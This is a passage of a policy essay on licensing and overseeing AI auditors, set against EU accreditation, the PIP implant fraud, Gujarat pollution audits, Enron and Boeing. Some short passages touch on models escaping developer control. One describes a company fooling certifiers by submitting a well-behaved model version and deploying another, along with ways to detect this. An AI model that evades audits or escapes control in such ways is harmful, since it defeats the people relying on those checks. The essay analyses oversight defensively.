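The first version of SB 813 offered developers a much stronger reason to take part. According to the drafting history in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), the Attorney General would have designated private bodies, called multistakeholder regulatory organizations, for renewable three-year terms to certify AI models and applications. If a certified product injured somebody, a court would have presumed that its developer had taken reasonable care. This presumption was rebuttable, meaning the injured person could still overturn it with evidence.

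Suppose a certified AI gives a factory worker dangerous instructions and the worker is hurt. Under the draft, the developer could have presented its certificate, and the worker's lawyer would have had to overcome it, perhaps by showing that the developer had ignored a known fault. That would have been expensive, because most of the evidence would have been inside the company. Certificates would therefore have been valuable, and developers would have had a strong incentive to buy them from the least strict certifier.

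Later drafts dropped the presumption and gave a new state commission the power to designate IVOs. In July 2026 the Assembly committee's amendments added a weaker provision, which the final law keeps. In a lawsuit over harm caused by AI, that an audit took place under a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. The developer can tell the jury about the audit, and the jury can decide how much weight to give it.

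This seems a better rule for a profession with no track record. A jury can give more weight to a thorough audit than to a perfunctory one, whereas under the presumption every valid certificate would have counted the same. But developers now have less to gain from a voluntary audit, so California may end up with designated IVOs that few companies hire.

### Objections from industry

Business groups opposed AB 1405 mainly because they thought the profession it would regulate barely existed. The California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and two other trade associations called the AI auditing ecosystem "virtually non-existent". They wanted auditors to hold certificates proving their expertise, face legal consequences for misconduct, keep business information confidential and follow standards that a court could rely on. The Business Software Alliance (BSA), another trade group, also said that AI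 auditing was immature and that it preferred a single national law. According to Citizen Portal's summary of a hearing, a witness for the Chamber called the bill "premature" and warned that a register without clear standards would "breed distrust".

These objections were to earlier drafts, and the final law does more to address independence. The critics still have a point about competence, because clients cannot tell from the register whether an auditor is good at the job.

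That does not mean the state should have waited. At the same hearing, the head of the Transparency Coalition, which supported the bill, said that "businesses would not work without audited financial statements" and that registered auditors could give the public similar confidence in AI. The Alliance for Secure AI, another supporter, saw the lack of reliable standards for auditors as the reason to legislate. The staff of the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection similarly concluded from the trade groups' letter that audit bills had kept failing because California had no way to decide who may audit, not because people lacked interest in audits.

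The history of the software engineering examination supports acting early. Few people took it when no employer or regulator required it, and few are likely to pay for rigorous training in AI auditing before companies have to buy audits. But a weak first standard could become permanent, since every firm already on the register would have a reason to oppose a harder one.

The Chamber had a different complaint about SB 813, whose June 2026 version created a seven-member commission to write standards for AI in every field, from health care to transport. The Chamber argued that no seven people could know enough, and asked whether the commission would have to follow the usual procedure for state regulations, with public comment and court review. Legislators removed the commission and gave a reduced set of tasks to the Government Operations Agency, which must convene working groups that include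 AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. Including these experts addresses the objection about expertise, but it also gives the companies under assessment a part in writing the criteria for their assessors, so it is more important that somebody supervises the agency.

TechNet predicted that differing state rules would leave developers with incompatible sets of best practice, citing an IVO proposal in Ohio and a pilot programme in Connecticut. SB 813 now requires the agency to align its criteria with existing standards and accept reports written for similar requirements, as far as practicable. That will help developers if other states do the same.

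### Illinois requires the audit first

Illinois mandated independent audits of large AI developers before a profession had formed to do them. Its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act passed the Senate by 52 votes to 5 and the House by 110 to none (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026), and the governor signed it on 6 July 2026. California and New York had already imposed transparency, safety and reporting duties on large AI developers, but Illinois was the first state to add an annual independent audit (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026).

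The audit requirement applies to developers that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year and that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. It takes effect on 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a developer first qualifies if that is later. From 2028, each developer must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control. The auditor checks whether the developer has substantially complied with the framework rules and assesses the developer's internal controls.

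The developer writes the framework and sets its own thresholds for dangerous capabilities, so a company with lax thresholds could follow them and pass the audit. A clean audit would show that the company had done what it promised, but not that its framework was adequate.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires the auditor to have "demonstrated competence", including experience employing or contracting with people with technical expertise in frontier model safety. The auditor must follow generally accepted auditing standards. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and payment must not depend on the result.

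Auditors get better access than many have had before. The developer must give them all materials reasonably necessary for their work, including unredacted versions of what it publishes. But it may require them to read the material on its premises and may restrict their note-taking.

The report must list the people who worked on the audit, their conflicts of interest and the methods they used, and the lead auditor must sign it. Within 30 days of receiving it, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. Outsiders can then at least see who did the work and how, which they will not be able to do from California's register. The lead auditor's signature resembles an engineer's seal, but the auditor holds no licence that could be revoked.

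A developer that fails to have the audit done, or breaks its own framework, faces a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. For a company just above the revenue threshold, the first penalty would be at most 0.2% of a year's revenue. Only the Attorney General can bring a case. The Act sets no penalty for an auditor who does careless work. The developer might sue the auditor for breach of contract, but it would have little reason to if the report was undeservedly good.

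Nobody has the job of deciding whether an auditor is competent. The developer judges first, when it hires one. The Attorney General might argue afterwards that an audit by unqualified people did not meet the law's requirements, but by then a year's review would have been wasted.

The meaning of "financial interest" is also unclear, because the Act does not define it. The column in CPA Practice Advisor notes that big accounting firms know how to check a company against a set of controls but would have to bring in expertise on frontier models. Specialist AI testing laboratories have that expertise, but many have research relationships with the developers. The column, whose writers co-founded an AI assurance company and would benefit from a larger market for AI assurance, interprets the Act as forbidding such relationships. This is less certain than it suggests. Owning the developer's shares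 would surely count as a financial interest, but the Act allows developers to pay for an auditor's services, so a past research contract might be acceptable.

Illinois requires companies to buy audits but does not regulate the auditors. California will regulate auditors, but when an Assembly committee reviewed the matter in July 2026, no bill requiring independent AI audits had yet become law in the state. Even so, an auditor working under the Illinois law would probably need to register in California if they used the same examination of a developer's framework to report on compliance with both states' laws.

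### Proposals in Virginia and Congress

Virginia considered an IVO framework but decided to study the idea first. LegiList's *HB 797* (2026) summarises a version that would have created a framework for bodies that check whether AI follows best practice for preventing injury and property damage. According to PolicyRisk, the version that became law instead directs the state's Joint Commission on Technology and Science to evaluate the feasibility and effects of such a framework and report to legislative committees. The governor approved it on 8 April 2026, and FastDemocracy's *Artificial intelligence; framework for person/entity acting as an independent verification org* (2026) gives 1 July as its effective date. A search in December 2026 found no published findings.

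A proposal in Congress comes closest to a real licence for auditors. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act. Under the draft, a federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation would license IVOs, set their qualifications and conflict-of-interest rules, receive their audit results, and suspend or revoke the licences of any that broke the rules. Large developers would have to retain a licensed IVO to verify their compliance twice a year.

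In the same month, Anthropic published a policy framework that also suggested exploring a licensing system for evaluators. Anthropic has an interest in how such a system works because licensed auditors would examine the company, but its support makes it harder to argue that developers could not accept one.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of six technology companies signed a voluntary agreement. It is called the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, and the companies are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, which is now part of SpaceX (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*).

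The companies that signed the accord agreed to adopt "robust internal controls" and to have an "independent external auditor" assess whether the controls were working. A committee of each company's board would evaluate the reports of internal and external auditors. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) report in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that the president called the accord "morally binding" and planned a committee of about ten people to oversee it. The accord leaves open the possibility that these steps could later become law.

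"Independent" and "external" describe the auditor's relationship to the company. The terms that Rugaber and colleagues quote include nothing about the auditor's training or experience, so a company could keep its promise by hiring someone with neither. Scribner, Mills and Curi (2026) report in *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* that Trump also told reporters the companies were "going to be policing each other". Competitors would have the expertise, but they might be too harsh on a rival, or too lenient with one that was about to review them.

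Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, reported on 6 December that the companies had set a deadline of 31 December for hiring external safety auditors, with control standards and board reviews to follow in January. They may therefore choose their auditors before settling the controls that the auditors are supposed to check. The auditors may then end up helping to write those controls, which would be a step towards self-review.

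The accord may still influence the profession more than any of the state laws. Firms hired this month will have a year's experience by the time Illinois requires its first audits in 2028, and a developer looking for "demonstrated competence" will probably turn to them. If those firms do good work, the companies will have created a useful profession quickly. But they will have picked its first members themselves, without any public test of their suitability.

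| Measure | Who is covered | Test of competence | Independence rule | Who can remove an auditor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California AB 1405 | Anyone who audits the AI controls needed for compliance with state law, from 2029 | None; firms judge their own staff | No impairing interests, self-review or job-seeking during the audit; a 12-month gap for staff who worked on its subject | Government Operations Agency; the Board of Accountancy investigates accountants |
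| California SB 813 | Auditors that choose to apply as IVOs | Agency assesses the organisation, under criteria due by 2028 | Freedom from the company's control; no pay tied to results | Government Operations Agency can end the designation, but not the right to audit |
| Illinois SB 315 | Auditors of developers with over $500 million in revenue, from 2028 | "Demonstrated competence", with no body to assess it | No financial interest either way; no pay tied to results | Nobody |
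| Virginia HB 797 | Nobody yet; the law orders a study | None yet | None yet | Nobody |
| Great American AI Act (draft) | IVOs that audit large frontier developers | Federal centre would set qualifications | Federal centre would set rules on conflicts | Federal centre |
| White House accord | Auditors of the six companies that signed | None in the reported terms | "Independent" and "external" | Nobody named in the reported terms |

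## How certifying bodies are accredited

Under the Illinois law, nobody can remove an incompetent auditor. Industry has long used a more complete system for certifying products and management, in which every checker has something to lose. A company pays a certification body to examine it and issue a certificate. A national accreditation body checks the certification body, and accreditation bodies from other countries check the national one. The same system covers medical laboratories, lift inspectors and, now, companies that develop or use AI.

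### What each checker can take away

| Who is checked | Who does the checking | What they inspect | What they can withdraw |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI company | Certification body, such as BSI | Policies, records and staff practice | The company's certificate |
| Certification body | National accreditation body, such as UKAS in Britain | Competence, impartiality and auditors at work | Accreditation, for some or all activities |
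| National accreditation body | Staff of accreditation bodies abroad | Its procedures, and its assessors at work | Recognition by other countries |

BSI, Britain's national standards body, also sells certification. Its auditors read a client's policies and records, interview staff and list failures to meet the standard, called "non-conformities". The client must deal with these to get a certificate. Certificates normally last three years, and auditors visit each year.

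The European Union's *Regulation (EC) No 765/2008* (2008) sets the rules for accreditation bodies. Each member state appoints only one such body, which may not make a profit, sell consultancy or own shares in the organisations it accredits. The people who assess a certification body may not also decide on its accreditation. The accreditation body must restrict, suspend or withdraw a certification body's accreditation if that certification body stops being competent or seriously breaches its obligations.

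Losing accreditation is less drastic than losing a licence. Where the law doesn't require accredited certificates, the certification body can still sell unaccredited ones to anyone who will accept them, so how much the penalty matters depends on whether customers know the difference.

Accreditation bodies also assess organisations that certify people, such as welders. Members of the European network had about 848 active accreditations of this kind in 2024, so an organisation that examined AI custodians could join an existing system.

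### Accreditation bodies examine one another

European co-operation for Accreditation (EA), an association of national accreditation bodies, reviews its members to check that they meet the requirements for accreditation bodies. According to EA's *Peer evaluation*, a team first reads the accreditation body's documents, then visits its office and watches it assess a client. A task force studies the team's report, and a council of the members decides. Evaluations in each field, such as testing or the certification of management systems, take place every four years, according to EA's *The EA MLA*.

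European co-operation for Accreditation (EA) scheduled 16 evaluations for 2024, including one of the United Kingdom Accreditation Service (UKAS). The evaluations took 1,241 person-days and found 133 non-conformities, about eight per evaluation, according to EA's *MLA Report 2024* (2025). From 2021 to 2024, EA carried out 68 evaluations and recorded one suspension.

That could mean that members fix their faults promptly, or that they go easy on each other. The evaluators all work for accreditation bodies, and colleagues abroad whom an evaluator judges harshly may inspect that evaluator's own office a few years later. But national authorities in the EU must accept certificates that rest on any successfully evaluated member's accreditation, so one careless member harms them all. Figures on how many faults reappear at the next evaluation would help show which pressure is stronger.

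The chain ends with governments, each of which must monitor its own accreditation body and correct it if it fails, taking account of what the peers found. The European Commission oversees the peer evaluation system and attends the council's meetings. Accreditation also has a worldwide layer, which relies on peer evaluation too. One organisation replaced two at that level on 1 January 2026, as IAF's *Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated Launch Unifies International Accreditation Organisations* (2026) announced.

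### Two standards for AI

For AI, the chain starts with ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in 2023. It covers an organisation's "management system", meaning the policies, responsibilities and routines it uses to run its AI work. UKAS's *Artificial Intelligence Management Systems (AIMS)* lists leadership, risk management, operational controls, performance evaluation and continual improvement among the standard's subjects. Companies can seek certification whether they build AI or only use it.

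ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, adds AI-specific requirements for certification bodies to ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for anyone who certifies management systems. The general standard's impartiality rules bar a certification body from advising clients on their management systems. If it has carried out a client's internal audits, it must wait at least two years before certifying that client. Staff who have advised the client must also wait two years before auditing it, compared with one year in California's AB 1405 for people who worked on the subject of an audit. Someone who took no part in the audit must make the final certification decision.

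The certification body sets competence criteria for each job, tests its staff against them and shows the evidence to the accreditation body. ISO/IEC 42006 specifies what auditors of AI management systems need to know. Staff still take no public examination, but the accreditation body reviews the certification body's assessment of them. California's register does not provide for this kind of outside review.

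BSI (2025) presented the new standard as protection against a "wild west" of unchecked providers. It noted that AI developers supply many of the assurance services sold in Britain. The warning is fair, but BSI profits from it by selling copies of the two standards and charging for certification against one of them.

UKAS piloted its accreditation before offering it generally. By September 2025, seven certification bodies were close to finishing and 12 more were in a second group, and UKAS assessors were watching audits in Britain, the United States, China and India. BSI became the first body UKAS accredited, and announced this on 17 November 2025. It had already certified KPMG Australia by July 2025. In March 2026, Manufacturing Chemist's *ISOQAR among first UK bodies to gain UKAS accreditation* (2026) reported that UKAS had also accredited ISOQAR. That month, BSI added American accreditation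 to its British and Dutch ones (BSI, 2026).

### Well-managed companies can have unsafe models

A certificate under ISO/IEC 42001 is much stronger evidence about how a company runs its AI work than about any particular model. Suppose a company's procedure is to test its fraud model every quarter, record the error rate and have a manager decide whether the rate is acceptable. The tests show that the model wrongly flags one honest customer in ten, and the manager records a decision to accept this. An auditor could question the company's reasoning about risk, but the company can keep its certificate without changing the model if it has followed a sensible procedure.

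Illinois has a similar problem, because an auditor there checks a developer against a framework that the developer wrote. But a check of management can stay current longer than a check of a model. When a company replaces its model every few weeks, a test result soon goes out of date, but the procedure for testing new versions might stay the same all year. Ideally, a client would want both an audit of the procedure and a recent test of the version it is about to use.

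For custodians, a certificate could confirm that an employer trains its reviewers, limits their workload and keeps records of the faults they catch. It could not show that they catch a large share of faults, because that requires measuring their catch rate, for example by planting known faults and counting how many they find.

### Notified bodies in European law

European law requires outside checks on some products, such as pacemakers and lifts, before they go on sale. Organisations called notified bodies carry out these checks. The manufacturer chooses and pays the notified body, much as it would any certification body, but a public authority must first have approved that body for the work.

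The AI Act uses the same method. Each member state has a notifying authority that assesses applicants, designates those that qualify and monitors them afterwards. The authority may leave the assessment and monitoring to the national accreditation body. *Notification*, from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, explains that the state then formally notifies the Commission and the other member states of the designation. A notified body must be independent of the provider whose system it assesses and must not have helped design that system. The authority can restrict, suspend or withdraw a designation, and the Commission can investigate if it doubts a body's competence.

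Most high-risk AI systems will never meet a notified body. Their treatment depends on what they do:

- Providers of systems for hiring, education, credit scoring or public benefits assess themselves and declare that they comply.
- Providers of biometric systems, such as face recognition, may assess themselves only if they have fully applied approved European standards. Otherwise they need a notified body, or in some police and migration cases a public authority acting as one.
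- AI in products such as medical devices goes through the checks that already apply to the product, with a notified body where the product's own law requires one.

If Britain were still in the EU, the Department for Work and Pensions could probably assess its Universal Credit advances model itself, much as it does now. Market surveillance authorities could challenge the result later, but no outside body would have to check it first. The competence that Article 26 of the EU AI Act requires of human overseers is not checked in advance either, because deployers are responsible for it and notified bodies assess providers.

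When a notified body does assess a biometric system, it reviews the provider's quality management and the system's technical documentation. It can examine the training and test data, and run its own tests if it finds the provider's tests inadequate. This assessment goes well beyond ISO/IEC 42001. A substantial change to the system requires a new assessment, which again raises the question of who decides what is substantial.

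Member states have been slow to set this up. They had to name their authorities by 2 August 2025, but *Who Oversees AI in the EU* found that some had not formally done so a week before the deadline. Medtech Insight's *Notified Bodies Warn Of Hurdles In The Way Of Their AI Designations* reports concern that late appointments could delay AI medical devices. Member states have also chosen different structures. Cyprus made its communications commissioner responsible for both approving notified bodies and policing the market, while Finland spread the work among several authorities, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu.

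The European Commission's *Article 35* requires the Commission to assign each notified body a number and publish an up-to-date list of these bodies. A search in December 2026 found no official total of bodies notified under the AI Act. The postponement of the high-risk duties gives states more time to designate enough bodies.

### The PIP breast implants

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company, sold breast implants to hundreds of thousands of women around the world. European rules required a notified body to approve the company's quality system, and PIP hired TÜV Rheinland, a large German testing firm. TÜV Rheinland's approval allowed PIP to put the CE mark, the European sign of conformity, on its implants.

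PIP had approval to use a medical-grade silicone gel, but for years it filled most of its implants with a cheaper industrial gel that nobody had approved for use in the body. TÜV Rheinland visited the factory eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced every visit. PIP's founder, Jean-Claude Mas, later admitted to police that he had told staff to hide the evidence before the inspectors came. TÜV Rheinland checked the quality system and the design documents, which described the approved gel. It did not test implants or check the company's purchasing records.

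The French medical regulator noticed an unusual number of ruptures, inspected the factory in March 2010 and found the industrial gel. PIP went into liquidation that month. In 2013 a French court sentenced Mas to four years in prison for fraud. Because PIP had no money left, many women sued TÜV Rheinland instead.

One of them, Elisabeth Schmitt, received her implants in Germany in 2008. She argued that delivery notes and invoices would have shown that PIP was not using the approved gel. In *Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland* (2017), the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a notified body had to take all necessary steps once there was evidence that a device might not comply, but had no general duty to make unannounced inspections, test devices or examine business records. The court left damages to national law, and Germany's Federal Court of Justice rejected Schmitt's claim that June.

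French courts were eventually less forgiving. An appeal court in Aix-en-Provence cleared TÜV Rheinland in 2015, but France's highest civil court overturned that judgment in 2018. In May 2021 the Paris appeal court found the firm negligent in a case involving about 2,700 women. TÜV Rheinland maintained throughout that PIP had deceived it too. That was true, but a safety check that depends on the manufacturer's honesty will miss the manufacturers who most need checking.

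German authorities had designated TÜV Rheinland and were responsible for monitoring it, but this oversight did not help. An official who had accompanied the auditors on one of their eight visits might have seen them correctly follow a procedure that did not include testing the gel. TÜV Rheinland remained a notified body and was later designated under stricter European rules for medical devices, which require unannounced audits, with tests of samples, at least once every five years.

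An AI company could mislead a certifier much as PIP did, by submitting a well-behaved version of its model and selling customers a different one. Checking for this could be inexpensive, and easier to do from outside than inspecting most factories. The certifier could open an ordinary customer account, send the product the test questions it used for approval without warning, and compare the answers with those from the approved version. It could also compare the model file in use with the approved file.

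### Britain considers people, processes and firms

Britain, which is outside the AI Act, has approached the matter by trying to build a good market for "AI assurance". The government uses this term for measuring and reporting whether AI systems deserve trust, which includes auditing. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) estimated that the British market had more than 524 companies and about 12,500 workers. But DSIT's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (September 2025) called the quality of the companies' services unclear. No organisation with UKAS accreditation issued the existing certificates of competence in AI assurance.

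DSIT compared three remedies it could support: certification or registration for individuals, a quality mark for processes such as bias audits, and accreditation for assurance firms. It thought certifying processes would make audits more consistent, but that certificates would be slow and expensive to obtain and hard to update as methods improved. They might also imply agreement about best practice where there was none. DSIT saw promise in accrediting firms but found too few standards to accredit them against.

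DSIT preferred to start with individuals, and warned that an immediate regulated body and professional standard "may be premature". The caution about regulation is reasonable, but DSIT's preference for individuals is harder to justify on its own evidence. An examination also needs agreed content, and DSIT admitted that it was unclear what combination of skills the work required. Its research with the Alan Turing Institute found that firms mostly trained auditors themselves because they lacked affordable courses with practical value.

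Esther Mallowah of the accountancy body ICAEW said in its *Trusted AI assurance roadmap outlines three quality assurance models* (2025) that existing assurance standards could apply to AI, though she left open whether they were enough. These standards would help with evidence and independence, but an auditor would still need to know how a model can fail.

*Going pro* (Groves, Winecoff and Bogen, 2025), a study by the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Center for Democracy & Technology, draws on interviews with 15 practitioners and experts about what an assurance profession would need. The interviewees broadly agreed that assurance professionals need technical knowledge, legal fluency and experience of managing risk, but disagreed about how much of each and how to apply it. They supported certification in general but did not agree on who should provide it. Some worried that standards would narrow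 audits to what the standards covered.

Fifteen interviews cannot show what the whole field thinks, and people who sell assurance stand to gain from professional status. But Groves and colleagues acknowledged that certification is "not a silver bullet". They recommended modular tracks, so that someone who audits AI in finance could qualify separately from someone who audits social media. This resembles a general licence with authorisations for particular systems, and it would mean examiners need not test everyone on everything.

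In June 2026 the British government launched the AI Assurance Stakeholder Consortium, led by BCS, the chartered institute for IT. According to BCS's *Government launches new consortium to build trust in AI*, the consortium has an initial term of one year to produce a voluntary code of ethics, a skills framework and a map of the information that auditors need from their clients. Its members include UKAS, BSI and the Ada Lovelace Institute. Their expertise is useful, but BSI will help define the skills for a profession in which it competes for work.

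techUK's *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* (2026), from the trade association that leads the consortium's industry group, names auditing as the likely subject of the first professional certificate. The National Physical Laboratory has also launched a Centre for AI Measurement, to give auditors better ways of measuring what a system does. But the code and the skills framework were still in preparation when techUK's *One year on* (2026) announced a progress meeting for 28 September, and no professional body yet existed to enforce either. Since the code will be voluntary, an auditor who breaks it will lose little unless clients, investors or insurers start to insist on it.

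## Who pays and appoints the auditor

Companies usually choose and pay their own auditors, so an auditor who gives a client bad news may lose the client. PIP hired TÜV Rheinland on these terms, and the companies that signed the White House accord will hire their auditors the same way. Training does not remove this conflict of interest, and an auditor may lose nothing by breaking a voluntary code. A licence helps only if losing it would be worse for the auditor than losing the client.

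### The price of an honest report

Suppose that an auditor who cares only about money finds a serious fault, and that the client will go elsewhere if the report mentions it. Let V be the profit the auditor expects from the client's future business, q the chance that somebody exposes a false report, and L the auditor's loss if that happens, including fines, damages and other clients. A false report keeps V but costs q × L on average, so honesty pays when

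q × L ≥ V

An auditor who expects to make $500,000 a year from a client for five years has a V of $2.5 million. If the chance of exposure is 10%, L must be at least $25 million. A small firm may go bankrupt before losing that much, and raising the fine beyond what it can pay would not deter it further.

| Remedy | What changes | Effect in this example |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat a random 20% of audits | q rises from 10% to 28%, if a repeat always exposes a false report | The loss needed falls from $25 million to about $8.9 million |
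| Revoke the licence of a dishonest auditor | L rises by the value of all the work the auditor can no longer do | Enough only if that work and any fines come to $25 million |
| Have a third party assign and pay auditors | V falls, because the client cannot reward or punish the auditor | If V falls to $250,000, a loss of $2.5 million is enough |

A ban on pay that depends on results, such as the one in California's SB 813, barely changes V, because the client can still pay a flat fee this year and hire a more agreeable auditor next year.

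Auditors can also save money by doing less work. If a proper audit costs c more than a perfunctory one, the condition becomes q × L ≥ V + c. Suppose c is $300,000 and a third party assigns the auditor, so V is zero. With q still at 10%, the auditor must stand to lose at least $3 million for a proper audit to be worth the extra cost. So somebody has to check the audits even when the auditor is independent.

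Real auditors are rarely this calculating. Bazerman, Loewenstein and Moore (2002) argued in *Why Good Accountants Do Bad Audits* that most biased audits come from honest people who read ambiguous evidence in their client's favour without noticing. If this is right, lowering V should work better than raising L, because punishment is a poor deterrent for a bias that people don't know they have.

### Pollution audits in Gujarat

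The best evidence comes from Gujarat, a state in western India that requires many of its most polluting factories to have a yearly environmental audit. Each factory used to choose and pay its own auditor, who measured its air and water pollution and reported the results to the state regulator. The regulator could close a factory or cut off its water and electricity.

Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013) ran a two-year experiment on this system with 473 plants, which they described in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. They left about half the plants under the old rules and changed four things for the rest:

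- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- A central fund paid every auditor the same fixed fee, which was high enough to cover real measurements.
- Engineers from independent technical institutions repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, a procedure known as back-checking.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were close to the back-checks.

The old system was largely a sham. Its auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for airborne particles, but back-checks found that 59% did. A suspicious number of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit.

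Under the new rules, auditors were 80% less likely to report a reading as within the limit when it was not. Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported more truthfully under the new one. This suggests the problem was mainly the incentives, not a shortage of honest auditors.

The plants then cut their emissions by 0.21 standard deviations compared with plants under the old rules. If readings typically varied by 100 units from plant to plant, that would be an average drop of about 21 units. The worst polluters made the largest cuts, probably because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for them and they now expected it to find out how much they really emitted.

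The experiment changed several rules at once, so it cannot show how much each one contributed. The inequality suggests that none would have worked as well alone. Random assignment and central payment lowered V, back-checks raised q, and paying auditors for accuracy gave them a direct reason to do the work.

It is also unclear how much of this would carry over to AI. A back-check works when two competent people who measure the same thing get nearly the same answer. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Ajeya Cotra warned that there are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful AI systems might try to escape human control. Cotra works for METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI systems, but wrote in a personal capacity. If two honest auditors can look at the same model and disagree, a back-check that contradicts the first audit does not show that anybody lied, so q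 stays low however many audits are repeated.

Gujarat also had hundreds of plants, a legal limit for each pollutant and a regulator that could close factories. Only a few developers build the most advanced models, and they mostly set their own limits. Someone who repeats an audit of an unreleased model could also learn far more trade secrets than an engineer who takes a sample from a chimney.

The parallel is much closer for ordinary AI systems. Thousands of employers use hiring software, and New York City already requires annual bias audits of it. A second auditor could rerun the calculation on the same data and should get the same answer. An experiment like the one in Gujarat would be feasible there, and legislators would probably learn more from it than from another survey of auditors.

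### Arthur Andersen and Enron

Arthur Andersen, one of the world's five largest accounting firms, audited Enron, an energy company in Houston. In 2000 Enron paid it $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting and other work. In February 2001 senior Andersen partners discussed whether Enron was too risky to keep as a client. Fees might reach $100 million a year, according to a memo of the meeting, and the partners decided to keep Enron. A month later, after Enron complained about Carl Bass, Andersen removed him from Enron matters. Bass was an in-house accounting expert who had objected to some of Enron's methods.

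Enron had used partnerships run by its finance chief to hide debts and inflate profits. It admitted in October 2001 that it had overstated shareholders' equity by $1.2 billion, and went bankrupt in December. Andersen staff had meanwhile shredded large numbers of Enron documents. A jury convicted Andersen of obstructing justice in June 2002, and the firm stopped auditing public companies that August. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005 because the judge had given the jury faulty instructions, but by then almost nothing was left of the firm.

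In principle, Andersen had a strong financial reason to be honest. Enron brought in less than 1% of its worldwide revenue of about $9.3 billion, and a dishonest audit put the rest at risk. But past experience suggested that L was small. In June 2001 Andersen had paid the SEC a $7 million penalty, equal to about seven weeks of Enron's fees, over its audits of another client, Waste Management.

The people making the decisions also had different stakes from the firm. David Duncan, the partner in charge of the Enron audit, had built his career on that one client. An AI audit firm could have the same problem if its lead auditor for a large developer has no other clients.

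Congress responded in 2002 with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which created a board to oversee auditors of public companies. The Act also lowered V. It barred auditors from selling most kinds of consulting to companies they audit and made lead partners rotate off a client after five years. It also gave the job of hiring the auditor to a committee of independent directors, though the company still pays the auditor.

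Andersen's collapse made it harder to punish the remaining large audit firms. In 2005 KPMG, one of the four left, admitted to helping clients evade tax. It paid $456 million and avoided a prosecution that might have destroyed it. Many observers thought the authorities did not want to be left with three. AI auditing starts with this problem, because only a few organisations can audit the most advanced models. If revoking a licence would leave developers with nobody to hire, auditors may reasonably doubt that the licensing body would do it.

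### Boeing's own certifiers

A custodian employed by an AI company would be in a position like that of some Boeing engineers. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has too few staff to check every part of a new aircraft, so it authorises employees of the manufacturer to approve much of the work on its behalf. Boeing had about 1,500 people in this programme, and the FAA office that supervised them had about 45. The engineers acted for the FAA, but Boeing paid their salaries and decided on their promotions. The FAA had appointed such engineers itself until 2009, when Boeing began choosing them.

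Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a faulty sensor triggered MCAS, software that repeatedly pushed the nose down until the pilots lost control. MCAS used only one of the two sensors that measured the angle of the wings to the oncoming air.

According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's final report on the aircraft (2020), one of the authorised engineers asked in 2015 whether a single faulty sensor could make MCAS malfunction, but the design stayed the same. The report also describes a simulator session in which a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly, and judged the result catastrophic. Several authorised engineers knew of this finding, but none reported it to the FAA.

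In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the authorised engineers who responded said they had experienced undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. Even competent and honest engineers may keep quiet in that position, because an employee who speaks up risks a job and a career. Suppose speaking up would cost a custodian a year's salary of $200,000, and losing the licence would cost $1 million in future earnings. Silence is then more profitable unless the chance of exposure is at least 20%. Only 45 officials supervised 1,500 engineers, or one for every 33, so the chance that anybody would notice a missing report was probably much lower than that.

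Delegation also has advantages. The authorised engineers knew the aircraft better than most FAA staff did and could raise a problem while the design was still easy to change. Like the FAA, an AI regulator would be short of staff and would need people who know the system from the inside.

Congress kept delegation but changed its terms in December 2020. The FAA must now approve each engineer a manufacturer selects, manufacturers may not interfere with these engineers' work, and the engineers may speak to the FAA directly. An AI licensing scheme could copy these rules. It could also require a company to explain to the licensing body why it dismissed or demoted a custodian, which would make retaliation riskier.

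In 2019 the FAA stopped letting Boeing issue the final airworthiness certificates for individual 737 MAX aircraft. In September 2025 it let the company issue some of them again, in alternate weeks, while FAA inspectors issued them in the other weeks. The agency could then delegate some of the work and still check it, by comparing its own findings with those of Boeing's staff. A regulator could split the approval of new AI model versions with a company's custodians in a similar way.

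### A clearinghouse for AI audits

The Gujarat researchers put a neutral party between factory and auditor, and an American think tank has proposed something similar for AI. In *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), a Federation of American Scientists memo, Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh ask Congress to create a federal clearinghouse. It would oversee AI auditing firms, accredit those that met minimum standards, collect fees from the industry to pay for audits, and decide which auditor examined which developer.

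The memo criticizes the fact that claims about AI safety still depend on tests by developers or vendors they select. It contrasts AI with cars, toys, medicines and aircraft, though Boeing's experience makes aircraft a less reassuring example than it sounds. Garcia and Siegel Singh prefer private auditors under federal oversight partly because they think recent Supreme Court decisions have left federal agencies less independent and less able to rely on their own expertise.

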